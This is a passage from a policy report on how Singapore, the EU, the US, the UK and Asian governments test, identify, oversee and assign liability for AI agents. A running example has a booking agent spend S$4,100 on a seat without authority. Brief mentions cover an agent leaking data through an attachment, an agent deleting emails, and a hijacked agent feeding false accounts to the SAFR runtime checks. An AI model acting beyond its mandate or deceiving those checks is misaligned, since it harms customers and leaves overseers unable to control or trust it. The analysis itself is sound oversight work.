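Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them when the draft appeared in May. A platform can also set rules for everyone who trades on it, as Quoine did when it made completed orders irreversible. But agents that meet on the open internet may have no earlier agreement, and a consumer is unlikely to negotiate one before sending an agent shopping.

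The seller's agent also has to decide whether to accept that the buyer's agent is authorized to spend the money. Technical proof of authority could show what the buyer allowed. Without it, the seller might argue that the buyer created apparent authority by giving the agent a working payment card, and the buyer might reply that a careful seller would have asked for proof. None of these cases settles which argument is right.

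## What tools exist for testing agents and identifying who is behind them?

A company can test an agent before deploying it and check its identity and permissions each time it acts. Singapore has tools for both, but the government designed most of its tests for software that gives answers. Singapore's schemes for identifying agents and checking their authority are mostly drafts and trials from 2026.

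### Testing what an agent does

Mei's agent finished by emailing her an accurate confirmation of a flight that would land at 10 a.m., in time for her deadline. A tester who graded only that email would have passed the agent and missed its earlier mistake of spending S$4,100 without asking.

To catch it, a tester has to build a copy of the agent's surroundings, with a fake airline system that offers the two flights, a profile that mentions an old business trip, and a dummy card. The tester then gives the agent Mei's request and examines the full record of its searches, tool calls and payments. Some checks are simple, such as whether the agent spent more than a fixed amount. Others need judgment, such as whether it should have asked her a question first. The tester must repeat the test many times, because the same agent may behave well in nine runs and buy the expensive seat in the tenth.

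Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time and a 30-step task about 55% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it or build later steps on it, so scores for single steps are a poor guide to performance on the whole task.

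*From Tasks to Teams*, a study of agents in finance, evaluated whole sequences of actions by six models that managed finances, shopped online and carried out transactions. The method exposed hazards that ordinary benchmark scores miss, with few false alarms. These included agents relying on out-of-date information, such as a price that has since changed, two agents interfering with each other by acting at the same time, and agents failing when the outside services they relied on were under strain.

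In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's minister said the methods and data for testing agents still need a lot of work. She expects systems with several agents to be much more complex to test.

### Singapore's testing kits

Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022. A company using it answers a checklist of questions about how it manages an AI system and runs software that tests qualities such as fairness and robustness. The original tests suited models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applications, but were of little use for an agent that operates other software.

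IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. IMDA released version 1.0 in January, drawing on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications and on comments from more than 60 companies. The kit covers risks such as hallucination, where a model makes something up, and the disclosure of private data.

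AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to test an application for data disclosure. Companies can run this and the kit's other tests in a tool called Moonshot. The user connects the application, selects the test and chooses how many prompts to send. A second language model, GPT-4o in the foundation's example, scores the responses, and Moonshot converts the score into a grade from A to E.

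The grade is easy to understand, but people can read too much into it. Two companies may both earn an A after sending very different numbers of prompts, and the judging model can make mistakes. A test that checks only an agent's responses can also miss what the agent does with its tools. For example, an agent might refuse to tell a customer someone else's address and then send that customer the address in an email attachment.

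In August, Cai Yinzhou asked whether the government was extending AI Verify to agents. MDDI referred him to the governance framework from January and did not mention AI Verify in its answer.

Singapore does much of its practical work on testing agents in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where specialist firms test companies' real applications. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the sandbox with IMDA, looks for cases that add to its knowledge, and in July 2025 it gave agents as an example. Testers must be able to distinguish testing a model from testing the application built on it.

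AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* lists a case in which the property company CDL worked with Knovel Engineering to evaluate agents for a real-estate task. The foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World* quotes an IBM speaker as saying that most of the firm's clients in the region were keen on agents that carry out multi-step work, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. This caution is prudent while testing methods are immature.

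The AI Verify Foundation plans to help small companies find competent testers through AI TAP, a scheme that will recognise testers with proven technical skills. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the aim is to produce results that others can reproduce and compare.

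Even a competent tester can't show that an agent will never fail. Suppose an agent handles 300 test bookings without a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a company that used the agent for 10,000 bookings a month could see almost 100 of them go wrong.

That calculation also holds only if the test customers resemble real ones and nobody changes the agent afterwards. Mei's booking company switched off the spending limit on a night with a long queue, so a test with the limit on would have revealed little about how the agent would behave that night.

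### Joint tests and national guides

Government-backed AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI, have begun to work together on agents. In 2025, their international network ran its third joint test, which focused on agents. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the work on cybersecurity.

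The participants tested several open-weight and closed-weight models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best, so the exercise doesn't show which agent a company should buy.

They also wanted agents to work accurately and securely in different languages and cultures. Testing this fairly requires realistic local data as well as a translated request. If a Korean user asks an agent to search a customer database, the names, addresses and documents in it should be realistic for South Korea. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the agent failed because of the language or because the data was unrealistic.

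The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists two of the institute's guides from 2024, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. The evaluation guide covers topics including toxic output, privacy, security and robustness. These all matter for agents, but a company would still have to work out for itself how to test a long series of actions.

Japan also takes part in a G7 scheme in which developers of advanced AI answer a questionnaire about their practices. By March 2026, 25 organisations had responded, including nine Japanese companies. The answers are public, so deployers can use them when choosing a supplier, but they are self-reported and do not replace testing.

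South Korea's checklist for companies that deploy agents is still a plan, and China's technical documents on agents deal mainly with how the agents connect.

### Who is the agent?

On 4 November 2026, Singapore's parliament debated a proposal by MP Tin Pei Ling for a national digital identity system for agents. In her reply, Jasmin Lau said that trust in agents depends on who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, AsiaOne reported.

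To answer the first question, IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the internet's domain name system (DNS) can identify agents across different platforms. Computers already use DNS to find the address behind a name, such as that of a company's website. The idea is attractive because almost every business already has a domain name, and only whoever controls a domain can publish records under it. An airline could therefore check whether an agent that claims to come from Mei's booking company appears in that company's records.

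Some of IMDA's partners already promote standards of this kind. Infoblox (2026) is developing one called DNS-AID, which helps agents find one another. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that writes internet standards, describes how it would work. It is easiest to find a particular agent at a known organisation, such as an airline's refund agent. The search takes more computing and time if the requester knows the organisation but not the agent, and more still if it knows only what kind of help it needs.

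Finding an agent does not show that it is genuine. GoDaddy supports a second standard, Agent Name Service, which gives each agent a unique name and a digital certificate that others can check. Scott Courtney, a GoDaddy vice president quoted by the Linux Foundation, argues that this infrastructure has worked for 30 years because no single operator owns it. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it would benefit if every agent needed one, but his point about ownership is still good.

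GoDaddy runs a registry based on the standard and gives registered agents a badge. According to Zawya's *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents*, anyone can use the registry to confirm which domain an agent belongs to. The registry confirms the organisation behind the agent only if the agent has gone through extended verification. A fraudster could register a domain that looks like an airline's and prove that an agent belongs to it. A customer who sees the badge might assume that someone has checked much more than the domain.

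Websites also need to recognise the agents that visit them. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth verifies this traffic cryptographically, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that Cloudflare and GoDaddy will support both Web Bot Auth and Agent Name Service. Web Bot Auth could settle complaints like Amazon's that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as an ordinary browser, though Amazon could still block the agent.

Payment companies are building their own identity checks. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa each have a protocol for agents that shop, and on 10 September they announced that they would work on common principles. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), which carries the companies' announcement, lists three shared elements:

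- a link from each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business
- common security and behaviour requirements
- continuous monitoring of transactions

Each network will keep its own verification and make its own decisions, so Mastercard could still reject an agent that Visa accepts.

### What may it do?

A seller can know whose agent it is without knowing what the agent may buy. In Mei's case, the agent did belong to the booking company and the card was valid. Mastercard has reported a live payment in Singapore, with the banks DBS and UOB, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport. The agent used a substitute for the card number, and a passkey verified the customer. These measures protect the card and make impersonation harder, but they wouldn't reveal that the agent had misunderstood what the customer wanted.

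GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an "Agent Mandate Credential", which an agent could use to prove which organisation it works for and also what that organisation has authorised it to do. GLEIF is the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The booking company's credential might, for example, allow the agent to rebook passengers until midnight and spend up to S$600 on each. The airline would then have known that a S$4,100 seat was outside the agent's authority.

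Someone still has to check the credential against each purchase, which is the purpose of Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published by MAS on 3 July 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. Banks usually assess a model before they deploy it and audit the results later. SAFR adds a check when the agent tries to act.

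It is meant for financial institutions, so suppose that Mei's bank runs the travel agent instead of the booking company, and that she has allowed it to spend up to S$600 without asking. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components, and a payment would pass through them roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes the purchase but cannot yet make it. It submits a record, called a governance envelope, of what it wants to do, why, and on what evidence. This one would include the S$4,100 fare, Mei's noon deadline and the two flights the agent found.
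2. The bank's system checks the agent's identity against a registry. It does this before it evaluates anything else.
3. The system retrieves the rules that apply from a controls repository. They may come from the bank's policies, regulation, the terms of the product or Mei's own instructions. Her S$600 limit is one of them.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with these rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
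5. An audit log records the decision. The system can add entries to the log, but nobody can secretly change earlier ones.

The outcomes, with examples from Mei's trip, are:

| Outcome | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The free transfer to the 4 p.m. flight |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, but the system flags it for review | A S$550 seat on an airline Mei has never used |
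| Escalate | The action waits for a person | The S$4,100 business-class seat |
| Deny | The system blocks the action | A payment by an agent that is not in the registry |

The bank sets these thresholds, and could instead deny any purchase above Mei's limit. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors the engine considers: whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The bank can judge the last factor only if it already has a good record of what the agent normally does.

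It also matters who receives an escalated request. A bank employee could confirm that the fare is real and that the card has enough credit, but only Mei knows that she could move her meeting. SAFR rightly criticizes the fact that escalation today is often an email or a dashboard flag with no deadline. If the flight is the next morning, a request that nobody answers until noon is as bad as a refusal.

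Some of SAFR's rules can be checked definitively, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, while others require an estimate, such as whether the evidence supports the agent's decision. The estimates are harder to trust because the agent supplies some of the evidence. MAS and its partners acknowledge that an attacker who takes control of the agent could make it submit a false but consistent account.

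Boksic suggests comparing the agent's account with a separate record of the requests it sent to other software. The suggestion is sound, although his company, Treblle, sells tools that make such records. A bank can also install SAFR as a gateway that intercepts the agent's outgoing requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. Alternatively, the agent can produce a record before each action. The gateway seems safer if the agent is hijacked, since it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. However, intercepted requests show what the agent tried to do but may not show why.

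SAFR can't make up for a badly written mandate either. If Mei had agreed to "any replacement flight" with no maximum price, the S$4,100 seat would have been within her instructions. The purchase would have stopped only if the bank's own rules treated an expensive, non-refundable ticket as risky enough to escalate.

MAS's partners have applied SAFR to payments, document review in wealth management, and drafting client materials. For other institutions, it is only a reference. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain.

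Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that MAS will ask about SAFR in future inspections. It argues that MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape the regulator's discussions with firms. The prediction is plausible, but a bank that uses different software to make the same checks should be able to defend that choice.

### Who is accountable?

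GovTech's internal registry is the simplest answer to Lau's third question. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reported that the registry will record who owns each agent and what the agent does. It is part of AI Assistant Desk, which GovTech is developing to give public officers secure digital assistants. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the assistants are for around 150,000 officers, to help with tasks such as coding, writing reports and scheduling.

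An investigator could use such a registry to find the right officer quickly. The registry's record of each agent's activity should also help the investigator judge whether the officer had the time and knowledge to supervise the agent, for example by showing that one officer owns far more agents than anyone could follow.

Tin proposed a much broader system, a registry that different parties could use to verify both an agent's identity and its mandate. She argued that because agents act on people's behalf, they are no longer just machines that people operate and must be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026).

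She has also pointed out that employees lose access when they leave a company, while an agent's permissions do not automatically expire when it finishes a transaction. She made this argument as co-president of MetaComp, which launched its own framework for verifying agents in April, Claw Times reported. This gives her a commercial interest, but the problem is real. If nobody had cancelled the booking agent's access to Mei's card, it could have bought another seat weeks later.

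A national registry would give sellers one place to check an agent and could let an owner cancel its authority everywhere at once. But it would be difficult to build well, because the operator would have to keep mandates up to date, protect them from attackers and prevent strangers from seeing what people have authorised their agents to buy. Sellers would also need to decide how to treat foreign agents that are not in the registry.

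Lau supported the aims of the proposal. She said the government wants agents to operate securely across platforms without creating separate "walled gardens", but she did not commit to a registry. Waiting seems reasonable while the technical standards are still changing, since a registry built on a standard that fails would be expensive to replace. However, companies may build the walled gardens in the meantime.

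A registry would help Mei only if it included her mandate, because she already knew which company ran the agent. If the registry had shown that she agreed only to a like-for-like replacement, the airline could have refused the order, or she could have used the entry as evidence later. The entry would not show whether the developer, the provider or the booking company had been careless, or which of them should pay.

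### Identity standards in China

China is working on many of the same technical problems, but state bodies have a larger role. Its GB/Z 185-2026 documents cover how agents connect, which overlaps with what DNS-AID and Agent Name Service are meant to do. The Chinese documents are technical guidance from the national standards system, while Singapore's IMDA is exploring standards that companies developed.

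China's approach could produce a common system within China faster, because regulators can build the documents into later rules. IMDA's approach may be easier for foreign companies to join, because these companies already use DNS. Neither is certain to work well for an agent that moves between the two systems.

Payment companies might partly connect the different systems for identifying agents. Ant International's Alipay+ links more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps with merchants, and Ant is working with Visa and Mastercard on their shared checks. An agent with credentials that all three recognise could pay in more places, but those credentials might not satisfy Chinese rules on registering AI services.

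As ASEAN chair in 2027, Singapore intends to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents in the region, Lau said.

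## How do Asian rules on oversight and liability differ from Western ones?

Western governments disagree as much as Asian governments do about who must supervise AI agents and who pays when agents cause harm. Common standards for testing and identifying agents would not settle either question. The European Union has the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, but most of it does not apply until December 2027. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mainly on general law and guidance, as Singapore and Japan do.

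### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. In July 2026, an amendment added "Agentic AI", as an emerging technology, to a list of technologies that outside assessors can apply to inspect.

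The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. Two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but for other systems the article does not require a person to approve each action in advance.

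Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

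In South Korea and Vietnam, a bank may be able to keep the loan-screening agent from the South Korean example out of the strictest category by having a loan officer approve its recommendations. In the EU, an agent that assesses individual borrowers would normally remain high-risk even with this approval.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch a loan agent in November 2027 rather than January 2028. It is unclear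 whether replacing the agent's underlying model would count as a significant change, though it probably should.

Booking travel is not on the high-risk list, so the AI Act would mostly require the booking company to make sure Mei knew she was dealing with AI. An older law, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, might help her more. Under the directive, an online seller must have the customer expressly accept that she is placing an order she has to pay for, or the order does not bind her. This rule covers passenger transport. Mei never gave that acceptance herself for the S$4,100 seat, but the airline could argue that the box she ticked allowed the app to accept for her.

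Data protection law also already applies to agents. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, unless a contract, a law or their explicit consent allows it. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by the French regulator CNIL and the government advisory council CIANum, explains that human involvement must be real and must influence the final decision, citing a 2023 judgment of the EU's top court. A bank that has an employee click "approve" on everything would still be making automated decisions.

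In a note, CNIL and CIANum recommend requiring a person's approval for agents' most critical actions and giving users an emergency stop button. They also recommend keeping records of which agents and outside services took part in a task, and in what order. CNIL presented the note as exploratory, so it creates no new duties.

A provider of AI agents in the EU has to deal with many laws at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, among others, in addition to the AI Act and the GDPR.

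### Compensation in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new product liability rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when the software is not part of a machine. Japan's product liability rules, and probably South Korea's, do not cover an agent that runs on a server.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely.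 The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A Japanese claimant gets much less help with evidence. The directive also keeps manufacturers liable for defects caused by software updates under their control, an issue that divided METI's study group.

Mei would still get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a purely financial loss such as an unwanted fare. It also excludes data used for work. A family may therefore have a claim if an agent on their home computer deletes their photographs, but a company has none if its coding agent deletes its customer database.

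Claims are normally made against the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component or an importer, not the deployer. However, a deployer can count as a manufacturer if it builds the agent, puts its own brand on it or substantially modifies it. Mei's booking company might count as one because it offers the agent under its own name. Switching off the spending limit would probably not be a substantial modification if the provider had included that option and assessed its risks.

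Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December.

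The rules will also vary somewhat between countries. For example, most let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not.

The Commission had planned a second directive to help people who must prove fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and published the withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

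Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak argument for having no directive, since each member state now keeps its own fault rules. The European Parliament's internal market committee had a better argument, that the proposal was premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The new product liability rules had not yet had time to work. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", the law firm Wiggin reported.

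For financial losses, Europeans depend on national law. According to CNIL and CIANum, French law includes liability for fault and liability for things in a person's custody. The second kind requires no proof of carelessness, so a deployer could be strictly liable for its agent if a French court accepted that software is a "thing". That is far from certain. CNIL and CIANum argue that an agent is not a simple passive tool, and they say it is unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a wrong purchase.

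### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive AI law and no single AI regulator (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop state laws from hampering innovation. It would rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than a new regulator.

US federal work on AI agents relies on voluntary measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes agents' security and identity. The initiative overlaps with what Singapore's IMDA is doing with technology companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, so it does not give customers a new right to compensation. Members of Congress have proposed requiring businesses to be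 able to shut down dangerous AI tools.

State laws are binding but unstable. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, with duties for developers and deployers. It then replaced the law with a narrower one on "automated decision-making technology". Chee reports that many saw this as a response to industry complaints and to a federal order that threatened to withhold funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in September 2025, but it covers developers of very powerful models, not companies that deploy agents.

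A less famous California law, AB 316, is more relevant to Mei. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

American courts are working out the rest case by case. METI cites lawsuits over self-driving cars and biased hiring tools. In one of the hiring cases, *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, which had supplied screening software to employers. The judge reasoned that Workday might count as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. This early ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, but it shows that delegation can make a supplier responsible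 as well as the deployer.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law either, and its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in a January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data.

In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued guidance for businesses whose AI agents deal with consumers. It says a business is responsible for what its agent does, as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Like IMDA's framework, the guidance is not binding, but the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the consumer law it explains. A travel company, for example, would therefore have a much stronger reason to follow the CMA's guidance than IMDA's.

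British financial firms must also make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business. The regulator can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, including one caused by an AI agent that treats customers badly.

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to fully automate most significant decisions about people, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and have a human review it.

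### Four points of comparison

The table covers the main rules, including some that do not apply yet. The last column is about claims outside a contract.

| Government | Who is the responsible human? | When must a person be able to step in? | Can delegation reduce the deployer's duty? | Must a victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Trained staff chosen by the deployer, for high-risk AI | While the system is running | No general rule | Not for injury, or for damage to private property or data, from a defective product; otherwise usually |
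| United States | No national rule | No national rule | In California, a company cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence | Usually; courts are still deciding when strict product liability covers software |
| United Kingdom | In finance, a named senior manager | After a significant automated decision, if the person asks | No; the business answers as it would for an employee | Usually |
| Singapore | Leaders, product teams, security staff and users share the work | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Guidance keeps the deployer accountable | Usually |
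| Japan | Someone the company names; for assistive AI, also whoever makes the final decision | Where the AI is not reliable enough alone | Yes, for substitutive AI | Yes, except for defective physical products |
| South Korea | The supplier arranges oversight of high-impact AI | During use; after some fully automated decisions, if the person asks | Internal use is mostly outside the AI law, but general law applies | Usually, except for defective physical products |
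| China | The user has the final say | Unclear | Not settled | Usually, judging by the Hangzhou ruling |
| Vietnam | The law requires human control but names no role | At any point | Not for high-risk AI | Not for high-risk AI |

South Korea and the EU both list risky uses of AI and require human oversight for them, but they make different companies responsible for that oversight. Under the EU's rules, a bank that uses an AI agent for loans would have to find competent overseers and give them enough authority. South Korea expects the agent's supplier to arrange oversight from a distance, which is worse than the EU's approach.

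An overseer is often a junior employee, who may get the blame for a bad decision without having had any say over the workload. The British rule for financial firms avoids this by holding a senior manager responsible, who can hire more staff or withdraw the agent.

Timing matters most for Mei because her agent bought a non-refundable ticket in less than a minute. Neither a stop button nor a right to human review afterwards would have helped her much. Of the approaches in the table, only Singapore's, which is voluntary, clearly calls for a person to approve such a purchase before it is made.

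The French proposal to require approval for critical actions is closer to Singapore's framework than to Article 14. CNIL and CIANum mention an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails and who had trouble stopping it remotely. Stop buttons work better for a system that makes a long series of small decisions, such as one that screens loan applications. The bank can halt it after the first few strange rejections and review them.

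Japan seems to be the exception, because its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is the only authority in the table that explains in detail how a company can reduce its duty to check decisions by delegating them to AI.

The difference is smaller than it looks. Liability under American and British negligence law also depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a company with a well-tested agent could make much the same argument there. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI does not rule out that argument, and METI would not accept "the AI did it" as an excuse either. Japan's guide is unusual mainly because it sets out what companies might have to prove.

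The United Kingdom has gone further than Japan, but only for self-driving cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while an authorised car is driving itself, and a company is responsible for how the car drives. The government must authorise the car first, so nobody is left to argue about whether it was good enough to replace a driver. No country in the table has a similar procedure for agents that shop or answer customers.

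The EU and Vietnam can both impose liability without fault, but they protect different people. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly rejects a shop owner's loan application, so she loses a valuable contract. In Vietnam, the agent is on the high-risk list if no credit officer independently approves its decisions. The bank must then compensate her for losses she can prove, even if it ran the agent properly. The EU's directive would not help her because her loss is financial.

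Someone injured by an AI agent in a household robot would be better off in the EU than in Vietnam. The EU's product liability directive would apply to any defective robot, while Vietnam's rule depends on whether the system is high-risk. A government could adopt both rules, since the EU's allows a claim against the manufacturer and Vietnam's allows one against the deployer.

### Is the divide between Asia and the West?

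The rules in the table do not divide clearly between Asia and the West. South Korea and Vietnam have risk-based statutes like the EU's, and theirs already apply, although South Korea is not yet imposing fines and Vietnam has given existing systems more time to comply. Singapore and Japan prefer guidance, as the United States and the United Kingdom do. Vietnam's liability rules for harm from high-risk AI are stricter on deployers than those of any Western government in the table.

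China fits neither group because it requires some AI services to register before launch while also setting national targets for the use of agents. The US and Britain have no general registration requirement like this. The EU will require registration of many high-risk systems, but its purpose is to protect health, safety and rights, whereas China's filing rules focus on services that could influence public opinion.

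Even governments that prefer guidance do so for different reasons. Singapore's officials write detailed advice, collect case studies and revise the advice within months. The White House would rather leave standards to industry. British regulators mostly explain laws that carry large fines, so their guidance is more like the agentic AI leaflet from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner.

Penalties differ more clearly by region, though with large exceptions. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking most of the AI Act's rules. South Korea's maximum fine is far smaller, and Japan's AI law imposes no fines. But China can shut down a service, and India's privacy law allows heavy fines.

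Whether a government acts before or after harm, and which company it holds responsible, are more useful distinctions than whether it is Asian or Western, and neither follows geography. The EU, South Korea and China put more weight on duties that apply in advance, while Japan and the United States leave more to the courts. Vietnam holds the deployer responsible first, while the EU's product liability rules place responsibility first on the manufacturer.

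### The case for each approach

Supporters of the EU's approach argue that the companies that profit from an agent should control its risks before it harms people who did not choose it and cannot inspect it, such as a rejected borrower. Strict product liability follows the same logic, because a manufacturer can improve its design or buy insurance and an injured customer can do neither. Supporters would defend the delay by saying that companies cannot comply with rules whose technical standards do not exist yet. That is reasonable, but it also means the EU promised protection before it was ready to provide it.

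South Korea's science ministry concentrates on suppliers because a supplier can build good controls once for thousands of customers, whereas a small shop may have nobody who understands AI. Vietnam's lawmakers instead require the deployer to compensate victims first. If the deployer is a bank, for example, the victim usually knows which bank she dealt with, and the bank is better able than she is to pursue a foreign developer. The two approaches would work well together if suppliers had to build the controls and deployers had to pay victims first.

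The White House argues that a start-up selling an agent across the country may have to follow dozens of state laws, a cost that a large company can afford more easily. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to companies that use AI, and courts can adapt them to real disputes rather than hypothetical ones. The cost of lawsuits weakens this argument, since few people would sue over a S$4,100 ticket if they first had to find out how the agent worked.

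British regulators would add that rules about results last longer than rules about technology. A company must not mislead its customers, whether it uses a clerk, a chatbot or an agent, and the CMA can enforce that without defining "agent". Singapore's ministers similarly defend guidance because engineers keep finding better controls and a statute might require outdated ones.

METI wants companies to be able to predict what a court will expect of them, so that fear of liability does not keep useful AI off the market. If people make more mistakes than a well-designed agent, a law that demands human checks everywhere could cause more harm than it prevents. But there are no clear standards for measuring whether an agent makes fewer mistakes than people.

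Defenders of China's approach say that officials cannot foresee every problem, so they learn from experience. Officials let companies try agents in easier settings, control sensitive ones more tightly and step in when something goes wrong, as they did within months of OpenClaw's release. A government with such broad powers can act faster than one that has to pass a statute or wait for a lawsuit, but customers have little say in when it uses them.

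## Does human oversight of agents work as the rules assume?

On 21 July 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that existing risk frameworks were largely designed for systems in which people stay involved in decisions, Fintech News Singapore reported. She added that it would be "quite a long time" before anyone fully appreciates the problems agents could cause, according to *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026).

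Most rules for agents still depend on a person who can approve, correct or stop what the agent does, and assume that this person will notice when to step in. Recent experiments suggest that people often miss these moments, especially when one bad action is hidden among many harmless ones.

### What reviewers miss

Researchers first studied automation bias in fields such as aviation, but it also appears when people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts have the same problem, because approving takes one click and rejecting usually means more work.

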